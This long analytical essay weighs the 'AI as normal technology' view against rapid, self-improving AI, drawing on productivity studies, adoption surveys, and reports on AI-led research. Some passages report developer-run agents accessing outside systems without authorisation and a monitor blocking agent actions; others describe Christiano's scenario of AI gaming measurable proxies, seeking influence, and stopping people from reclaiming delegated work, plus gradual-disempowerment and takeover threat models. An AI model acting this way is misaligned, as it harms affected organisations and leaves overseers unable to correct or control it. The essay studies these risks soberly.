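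Daron Acemoglu applied similar reasoning to the whole American economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He started with research suggesting that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their value, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of these within ten years. Experiments suggested a saving of 27 per cent in labour costs, or about 14.4 per cent of total costs. The gain in productivity over ten years is then

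0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent.

Acemoglu lowered this estimate to 0.53 per cent because AI would probably do worse on the harder tasks still to come. Most people would not notice a change of either size over ten years.

Others used much the same method and got larger numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated in 2024 that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The OECD estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points the same year. In November 2025 Anthropic used conversations with its own AI to estimate how much time that year's systems could save. It calculated that they would add 1.8 points to annual growth in output per hour if firms adopted them throughout the economy within ten years. Anthropic sells the AI it studied, and the conversations don't show how long users spend checking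 the answers afterwards.

The estimates differ so much because the method multiplies several uncertain numbers. Doubling each of Acemoglu's three inputs would make the result eight times as large, or about 5.3 per cent over ten years. That is still only about half a percentage point a year, so someone can think Acemoglu was far too pessimistic and still expect ordinary growth. His method was a reasonable way to assess the AI of 2024, but it takes AI's abilities as given and largely leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, so it can't rule out much larger effects from systems that do most tasks.

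### How many firms use AI, and for what

The best regular data on AI use by American firms come from a Census Bureau survey of whether businesses have used it in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only use "in producing goods or services". The bureau then changed this to "in any business function", which also includes tasks such as writing advertisements or organising accounts. EIG, a think tank, gives the figures before and after the change, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives those up to May 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported the latest figure in August.

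| Period | Use the question covered | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17–20% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | About 22% |

Poleg, a writer who charts the series, warns against reading the jump from 10 to 17.3 per cent as two months of growth, because the wording of the question changed between the two figures. Use rose steadily under each wording. The share more than doubled in less than two years on the old question, and rose by nearly five percentage points between November 2025 and July 2026 on the new one.

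Short dips in AI use have also misled people. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that use had fallen at the largest firms, and that AI use at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by one percentage point to 11 per cent. Later figures don't support the idea that adoption had stopped. Firms' plans have been a better guide. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption had matched that expectation by the end of June.

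Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it is lower than the share of workers they employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the Census survey, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Between 50 and 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it. Most adopters used AI narrowly, with 57 per cent having introduced it in three or fewer business functions.

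Other surveys give much higher figures. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a study of about 6,000 firms in four countries, which found that 78 per cent of American firms used some kind of AI around the end of 2025. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI in August 2026. The four-country study counted older techniques, such as machine learning for processing data, and the programme's graduates are not typical small businesses. A writer could therefore cite 22 per cent or 86 per cent for the same summer to argue that adoption is low or high.

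The surveys agree more closely that firms make only limited use of AI. Only 15 per cent of the Goldman Sachs group had fully integrated it into their main operations. Among small-business workers who used AI, 6 per cent used it to automate work with little human involvement. The executives in the four-country study used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28 per cent never used it.

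Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that each hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than it would have without AI. The total gain was small mainly because people used AI for so few hours, and their use could rise quickly.

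In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, nearly half of respondents from companies with revenue above $5 billion said their company had begun to scale up its use of AI, compared with 29 per cent at companies with revenue below $100 million. But only 39 per cent of all respondents reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect wide use with little effect on profit at this stage. The bottom of a J-curve would also look like this, and McKinsey's figures don't show whether a company is building something valuable or wasting its money.

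### What AI has done to output and jobs so far

In the four-country study, 89 per cent of firms said AI had made no difference to their productivity between 2023 and 2025, and more than 90 per cent said it had made no difference to employment. On average, executives thought it had raised sales per employee by 0.29 per cent. These are managers' impressions, and managers may not notice a gain of half a per cent, though they would probably have noticed if AI had replaced a tenth of their staff.

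In programming, a gain in one task could largely fail to reach customers. Suppose AI tools let a company's programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, but the company releases only 30 per cent more software. If everything else takes as long as before, the bottleneck formula implies that writing code had taken up about 36 per cent of the work. Testing, review and deciding what to build would account for the rest.

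Even the extra releases might add little to the economy. Users have limited time and attention, so they may not want more software. To find out what AI has added, economists therefore need to measure what people use or pay for, not only how much code programmers write.

The most careful evidence on pay and hours comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teachers, accountants and software developers. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and their results ruled out average effects larger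 than 1 per cent. The surveys were in 2023 and 2024, before capable AI agents were widely available.

By contrast, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among 22 to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Higher interest rates and a correction after the technology industry's over-hiring in the pandemic could explain part of this, but the decline remained after the researchers allowed for shocks that affected whole firms. AI is therefore a plausible cause of at least some of the decline.

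The Danish and American results can both be right. An employer who needs fewer junior staff can stop hiring without dismissing anyone or cutting anyone's pay, so research that focuses on people who already have jobs may miss the effect. The studies also cover different countries and years. The Stanford figures are also consistent with national statistics that show little change. If the young workers affected made up 2 per cent of all employees, a 13 per cent shortfall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.3 per cent.

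Thompson, who generally accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market, relied on those national statistics. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, he cited average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and pay even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are good evidence that AI had not yet disrupted the American labour market as a whole, but they are much less reassuring for a graduate looking for a first programming job. A gradual transition could still be hard on people who start their careers during it.

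### The start of a slow climb or of a steep one

The slow effects of AI so far are consistent with continued gradual spread, but also with the early part of a steep curve. The bottleneck formula shows how steady progress could produce slow gains at first and much faster gains later. If AI could do an additional 10 per cent of a job every year, the maximum output per hour would be 1.43 times the original level after three years, twice that level after five and ten times after nine.

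The Census figures leave similar room for disagreement. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3 to about 22 per cent in eight months. If it keeps rising by about 0.6 percentage points a month, it will reach half by mid-2030, but if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will get there in late 2028. By March 2027 the two projections would differ by only about one percentage point. Neither projection shows whether firms would be reorganising their work or only using chatbots for tasks such as writing emails.

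Measures of how deeply firms use AI could distinguish the two futures sooner. One sign of a steep curve would be a rapid rise in the number of business functions in which firms use AI, or in the share of firms that let it complete work with little supervision. Another would be new firms built around AI taking customers from older ones. Such firms would have no older way of working to replace, so their growth would weaken the argument that reorganisation takes decades.

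Executives in the four-country study expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent between 2026 and 2028 and to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent, although 60 per cent of firms expect no change in productivity. If the same firms report productivity gains of 10 per cent in 2028, the estimate that AI will take decades to spread through the economy will look far too long. Gains close to 1.4 per cent would favour the gradual view for those years, during which AI systems will probably have become much more capable.

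## How the gradual path could be overtaken

AI's effects have been slow so far but could accelerate sharply, and the usual account of how this would happen begins inside the AI companies. People who hold this view can accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about today's hospitals and courts. But they expect the AI industry, which makes the systems everyone else will use, to automate itself long before other industries do.

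### From automated research to automated work

AI companies face few of the barriers that slow other firms. Their researchers mostly write software and run experiments, a computer can check many of the results, and the companies can use new models long before the public can. If AI could do the research, a company could run a hundred thousand copies of a good researcher instead of competing to hire a few hundred people.

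The extra research would then speed up progress, so improvements that would have taken people ten years might take one or two. Far more capable systems would arrive while most firms were still learning to use chatbots.

The last part of the argument is the most damaging to the gradual view, because "strong AGI" would remove many of the barriers to its own use. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk written jointly by people on both sides of the debate, defines strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. A firm that hires a good accountant doesn't have to redesign its office first, because the accountant learns how things are done there. Software that could do the same would need much less of the reorganisation that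 delayed the adoption of electric motors, and it could write its own connections to a hospital's old computer system.

This argument is convincing for barriers that come from the limits of today's systems, such as unreliability and missing tacit knowledge, but less so for barriers that other people impose. A brilliant AI doctor would still need legal permission to prescribe, and a five-year drug trial would still take five years. Nobody knows how much of the delay comes from each kind of barrier, so even a very rapid advance in AI could affect fields unevenly, changing accountancy in months but medicine over decades.

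### When more research means faster progress

Automating research would not guarantee an acceleration, because discoveries usually get harder as the easy ones run out. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion may not follow.

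One measure of software progress is how much computing power a developer needs to train a system of a given ability. If the developer needs half as much as before, the software is twice as efficient. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of research it can do each month. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency. If it less than doubles efficiency, the work needed for each improvement grows faster than the AI's ability to do it, and progress slows.

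The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took a year.

| Effect of doubling cumulative research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rises 4 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Efficiency rises 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Efficiency rises 1.4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

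The four doublings take 31 months in the fastest case and 15 years in the slowest, although AI does all the research in both. The fastest case can't continue for ever, because it would give infinite efficiency after about 41 months, and real software would reach some limit before then.

Better software may raise research effort by more or less than the table assumes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities: how much progress extra research produces, how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and how much AI's capability rises as software improves. Without more staff or chips, progress accelerates only if the product is greater than 1.

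They estimate this roughly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. By their estimate, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent.

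The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high.

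This is some evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but small changes to the assumptions can reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that estimate and no other changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If AI had made engineers only 1.5 times as productive by the end of the first ten points, its effect would have had to grow by about 18 per cent per point over the last six to make them four times as productive.

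Other errors could raise the threshold. If companies are putting much more effort into research than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is producing less progress. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the paper called the numbers a first draft and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

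### Why chips and experiments could slow the loop

AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and that requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for the final training of models it released. Most of the rest was used for experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

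Suppose a project needs two weeks of thinking and programming and three weeks of computer time. AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would cut the project from five weeks to three. To save more time, it would have to choose better experiments or learn the same things from smaller ones. Good human researchers do this, so better AI researchers might too. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results are inconclusive.

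Small experiments may not be enough, because some improvements work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that software efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models and 1.5 for small ones. AI researchers might therefore discover better methods but lack the chips to benefit from them.

Progress could also accelerate only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Whether it would last long enough to transform the economy depends on how much AI improves before the other process becomes the bottleneck.

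They also consider an acceleration that mostly stays within AI research. AI could become extraordinarily good at tasks a computer can check, such as improving code or proving theorems, but make slow progress at running a merger or calming an angry customer. AI companies might then report astonishing results for years while most workplaces change gradually.

More money could loosen these limits, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this second feedback loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of work in other sectors led to a singularity, or runaway growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough, but people who expect a gradual future doubt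 that it will.

### What developers and testers measured in 2026

The best-known evidence that AI is becoming capable of longer pieces of research is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task AI can complete by how long the task takes a person. The horizon was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the horizon now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. If that continued from 12 hours in February 2026, AI would manage tasks that take a person a month of work by the middle of 2027.

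However, METR has almost run out of tasks long enough to test this. In May 2026, it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks do not give reliable results above that length. If horizons began to rise even faster, or stopped rising, METR might not be able to tell. Even with a 12-hour horizon, AI succeeds at tasks of that length only half the time.

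Anthropic has published a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude led the task or did large parts of it under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

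Anthropic produced these figures about itself, using Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and other records. Claude then investigated how staff did each task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI had done. The rating scale may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If Claude had been just short of "leading" many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into the higher category by August.

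The pace of research had risen much less than Claude's share of the work. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Each engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Research sped up less partly because people still have to review the code, which has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, as The Decoder reports.

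If research doubled in speed and stayed at that pace, ten years of progress would take five. Institutions would have less time to adapt, but that time would not keep shrinking as it would if the acceleration were self-sustaining.

Progress could also speed up greatly before AI works entirely alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. A company that still employed people to choose its research goals could therefore move far faster than its regulators. Anthropic expects something like this if its efficiency gains continue under human direction, with companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more. If companies in many industries changed that way within a few years, the result would be hard to call mundane, even if no AI had escaped human control.

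### Agents try to write a research paper

Anthropic's index measures how much of the existing work Claude does, but not whether AI could run a research project from start to finish. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personalities language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on.

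Each research question went to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and access to chips and the internet. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Even specialists had underestimated them. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

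The agents failed mainly at judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small, weak tests, and spent less than half of their credit. When their own automated reviewer found serious problems, they usually narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

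This is good evidence that those agents could not replace a strong research team in mid-2026, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the study, and the result suits their view, although the team published the reviews so that others could check them.

AI companies may not need agents that can do open-ended research. Much of their progress may come from improving measurable targets, such as the cost of training a model, and AI already does well at that. Cunningham and colleagues cite developers' reports in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but did badly at complex debugging. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much AI development depends on open-ended research.

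The automated reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. A reviewer that could reliably recognise good research could help developers train agents to produce it. But this one saw only bad papers, so it may reject every paper, good or bad.

### Losing control before deployment

In 2026, agents run by AI developers accessed outside organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI paused some training after one such breach, according to Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. People who expect a gradual future often rely on slow deployment for safety, because hospitals and banks can test a system before they trust it. Slow deployment doesn't help if an agent causes harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

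The breaches also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that firms will control AI because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. The developers had expert staff and strong reasons to prevent them, but still failed. Competition may make the problem worse if a company fears that a pause will let a rival overtake it.

But the breaches do not show that AI is about to improve itself or that nobody can control it. OpenAI's pause is the kind of response the gradual view expects. A careful developer could learn from such failures if it notices them while they are still small.

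Supervising agents will get harder as companies run more of them. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. Another automated system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people looked at roughly 50 of them. Anthropic therefore relies mostly on software to supervise its agents, and its control over them is limited by how well that software works.

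### Objections to "normal technology"

Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* often start with its comparison to electricity. They argue that AI might help redesign the workplaces that adopt it, which an electric motor could not do. If so, the forty years that factories took to reorganise around electricity are a poor guide to how long AI will take. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that managers, workers and regulators must still agree to the changes, and that a lack of good designs has never been the main obstacle to agreement. This reply is stronger for air traffic control than for a new firm, which has no old systems or staff to reorganise.

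Another objection is that slow adoption is better evidence about institutions than about the technology. A change could begin slowly and still end up unlike anything before it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. Narayanan compares AI's eventual effect to that of the industrial revolution and says future jobs will be radically different. The dispute is therefore less about the size of the change than about how long it will take and whether people will stay in charge.

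Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who use AI to remain better than AI alone at many jobs. Critics cite the history of chess in response. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of people and computers, which for years could beat a computer playing alone. By about 2013, the human partner no longer added anything. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the same thing need not happen in management or politics, but it shows that the advantage of such a partnership can be temporary.

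Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions in their 2025 essay, that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Research by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that AI could match superforecasters by mid-2027 if its recent improvement continues. In a controlled experiment published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than its human opponents in most debates when it had personal information about the people it was trying to persuade. Neither result refutes the predictions, because AI would have to beat the best forecasters rather than match them, and the experiment measured persuasion in debates rather than whether people acted against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks more likely to fail soon.

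The most serious objection concerns recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan allowed as an exception in his July 2026 talk. A critic can reply that this exempts the event under dispute. Continued gradual change would support the framework, but a break from it would fall under the exception and not count against the framework.

Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In a 2025 essay, he and Kapoor similarly argued that no level of capability will lead to sudden effects across society. That claim could be wrong. For example, a company might automate its research and produce systems that learn any office job in a week, and thousands of firms might adopt them within a year.

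### What both camps expect

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, collaborated with Narayanan and Kapoor on the Asterisk essay. It came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The essay lists eleven points of agreement, six about AI and five about policy.

Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with firms handing over tasks gradually as the systems become reliable. They also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the result will not be normal. They expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and they consider the problem of making AI reliably share people's values unsolved. Both want more openness and independent audits, governments that understand the technology, and a ban on giving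 current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

They disagree most about timing. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 when they wrote the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The camps agree about the next few years, so much of the evidence people quote cannot show which is right. Both think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Neither high scores nor embarrassing failures will therefore settle the argument. Both also think the world of early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, though the *AI 2027* camp only just agrees.

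The essay gives two observations that would count against the normal-technology view. The table adds two that would count against the *AI 2027* view. These follow from the *AI 2027* argument that automated research leads to rapid acceleration.

| Observation | View it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Strong AGI is developed and deployed by about 2035 | Normal technology |
| AI achieves recursive self-improvement | Normal technology |
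| AI does nearly all AI research, but progress barely speeds up | *AI 2027* |
| AI beats every research benchmark, but for years cannot run a research project | *AI 2027* |

Some of these observations would be stronger evidence than others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful, but that self-improvement would only make it more likely that they are wrong. A delay of a few years would not necessarily refute *AI 2027*, since two of its three median forecasts were already 2033 or later. It would be much harder to defend if AI had taken over nearly all the research and progress still hadn't accelerated.

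A few companies hold most of the evidence for these tests. Both camps say a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and want developers to quickly share information about their systems' capabilities and failures. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers for more specific figures, including how fast software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on what share of research budgets companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase doesn't fill that gap because it doesn't include the starting point.

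## How ordinary change can still end badly

People who expect gradual change could be right about its pace and still be wrong to find it reassuring. Slow change gives people time to test new systems and fix mistakes before they depend on those systems, but gradual losses are easy to overlook. Fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the practice spread over decades without upsetting existing institutions. The lead poisoned people the whole time, and most governments took half a century or more to get rid of it.

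### Who gets the gains

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology, but they still expect its downsides to mirror those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and give inequality as an example.

Suppose AI raises output per worker by 2 per cent a year for ten years, or about 22 per cent in total. If pay rises at the same rate, someone who earned £30,000 at the start earns about £36,600 after ten years, adjusted for inflation. If AI weakens workers' bargaining power and pay stays flat, that person still earns £30,000 and the gains go to the owners of firms. The economy could grow at the same rate in both cases, so a growth forecast can't show which one will happen.

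*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, recommends taxing profits adequately and redistributing the money, enforcing antitrust law, and making companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. It acknowledges that these reforms aren't specific to AI. Existing legislatures and courts could carry them out, but the extra time that slow change allows wouldn't itself give them a reason to act.

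### When institutions pursue what they can measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a less familiar danger, which arises because trial and error works best for goals that someone can measure quickly. An AI system can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep those that work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether he decided well.

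As AI improves, firms and governments get much better at reaching measurable goals, so they rely more on proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what they want. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 60 per cent of them, so the police record 600. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and lower the recorded figure to 540. A tiresome reporting form that cut reporting to 45 per cent would lower the figure to 450 without preventing any burglaries, so a system that searches for the lowest recorded figure would choose the form.

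In the story Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people notice such failures at first and choose better proxies. Eventually this work becomes too complicated for them, so they automate it and give the new systems measurable goals as well. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, so experts can't agree on whether anything has gone wrong.

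The slow decline could also end suddenly. Some AI systems might seek influence and behave well only because good behavior gets them more of it. During a war or natural disaster, many of them could fail or turn against people at once. Christiano adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as a warning.

Christiano's essay depends most on the assumption that people fail to solve "intent alignment", which means making AI systems try to do what their users want. If a police chief asked an aligned system to reduce burglary, it would not cheat. Christiano states this assumption openly, so the essay describes what failure would look like without predicting that it will happen.

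The best objection is that voters, courts and markets correct slow harms. A survey asking households whether they had been burgled would expose the police in the example, and opposition politicians would have reason to publish it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of company for AI agents, makes a similar argument about a related danger. It says that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments can tax and redistribute what AI-run companies own.

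*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democracies to check the power of technology companies and their AI, because democratic oversight already does nothing to reverse inequality. That goes too far, since American wealth became much less concentrated in the decades after the late 1930s, partly because of taxes and labour laws.

A more convincing reply is that people can lose the ability to make corrections. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For* (2026) compares reliance on AI to representative democracy, in which citizens can safely delegate lawmaking only if some of them can still understand, criticise and replace their representatives. Similarly, a burglary survey helps only while someone knows how to design one and has the standing to challenge the official figure. Slow change gives people time to maintain these skills, but it can also last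 long enough for the skills to be forgotten.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano gave another reason why correction might come too late. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop them from taking the work back. The objection is therefore strong for the early years of his story but weaker for the later ones.

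### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people because economies, states and cultures have needed people to take part. For example, a government that depends on workers' taxes and soldiers' loyalty has a reason to keep both groups healthy and reasonably content.

That reason weakens if machines can do the work better and more cheaply. Employers then replace workers, governments automate administration, and AI produces more of what people read and watch. Decision-makers who resist lose out to those who don't. These pressures also spread from one part of society to another. For example, a company that has replaced its staff has more money and more reason to lobby against a tax on automation.

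*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the argument to government, saying that institutions will rationally remove human judgment if they see it as an expensive bottleneck. Some of the bottlenecks that slow the spread of AI also give people a say in decisions. For example, a planning office that uses AI for all its paperwork but still takes 95 days to decide could save many of those days by dropping public consultation.

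The account depends most on the claim that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. But states also support pensioners, most of whom no longer work, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one afterwards. Institutions can evidently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Neither case is a full test, since pensioners vote and Norway still needs its workers.

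*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest objection to the economic part of the argument. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own capital and receive large incomes from it. Power would then pass to a small group of people. This is a good argument against total disempowerment, but people who own almost nothing would still lose power.

According to the same critique, people might be able to respond to these problems as they emerge, and handing decisions to AI may not be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might handle complex problems better and even increase people's effective control. A future in which people make fewer decisions could therefore be good or bad, depending on what the AI systems do and whether people can still overrule them.

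Others doubt that the problem would arise at all if AI systems reliably did what their designers intended. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* explained that, on this view, people don't want bad things to happen, so they could ask an AI what was coming and what to do about it. The commenter also offered a counterargument, a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wiser. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that a corporation's AI systems can easily share information and plans, while individuals' AI systems serve people with different goals.

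This path is gradual, but it requires AI to outcompete people in most roles, which is more than a normal technology would do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, institutions will still need most people, and the danger will be mainly to groups whose work AI has replaced.

### When small harms add up

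Existential risks are threats of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause either outcome. A decisive catastrophe results from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse.

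AI-generated propaganda might reduce trust in government while cyberattacks disrupt services and job losses strain public finances. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, since a government that few people trust will struggle to organise a response to a cyberattack. A modest shock could then spread from one weakened system to the next. Kasirzadeh uses this account to connect people who worry about extinction with people who worry about present harms such as surveillance, two groups that often argue.

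The crucial assumption is that damage outpaces repair. For example, a society that starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 5 a year to harms from AI and regains 3 through repairs would have 50 left after 25 years. A shock that removes 60 points would then destroy it, though it could have survived the same shock at the start. If repairs restored 5 points a year, it would still have 100 points and would survive.

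Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes the best published objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, which is that they describe only feedback loops that make things worse and leave out the resistance that might slow or reverse the process. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. The European Union's job protections and social security may also absorb layoffs better than American institutions would, so the same decline is unlikely to happen everywhere.

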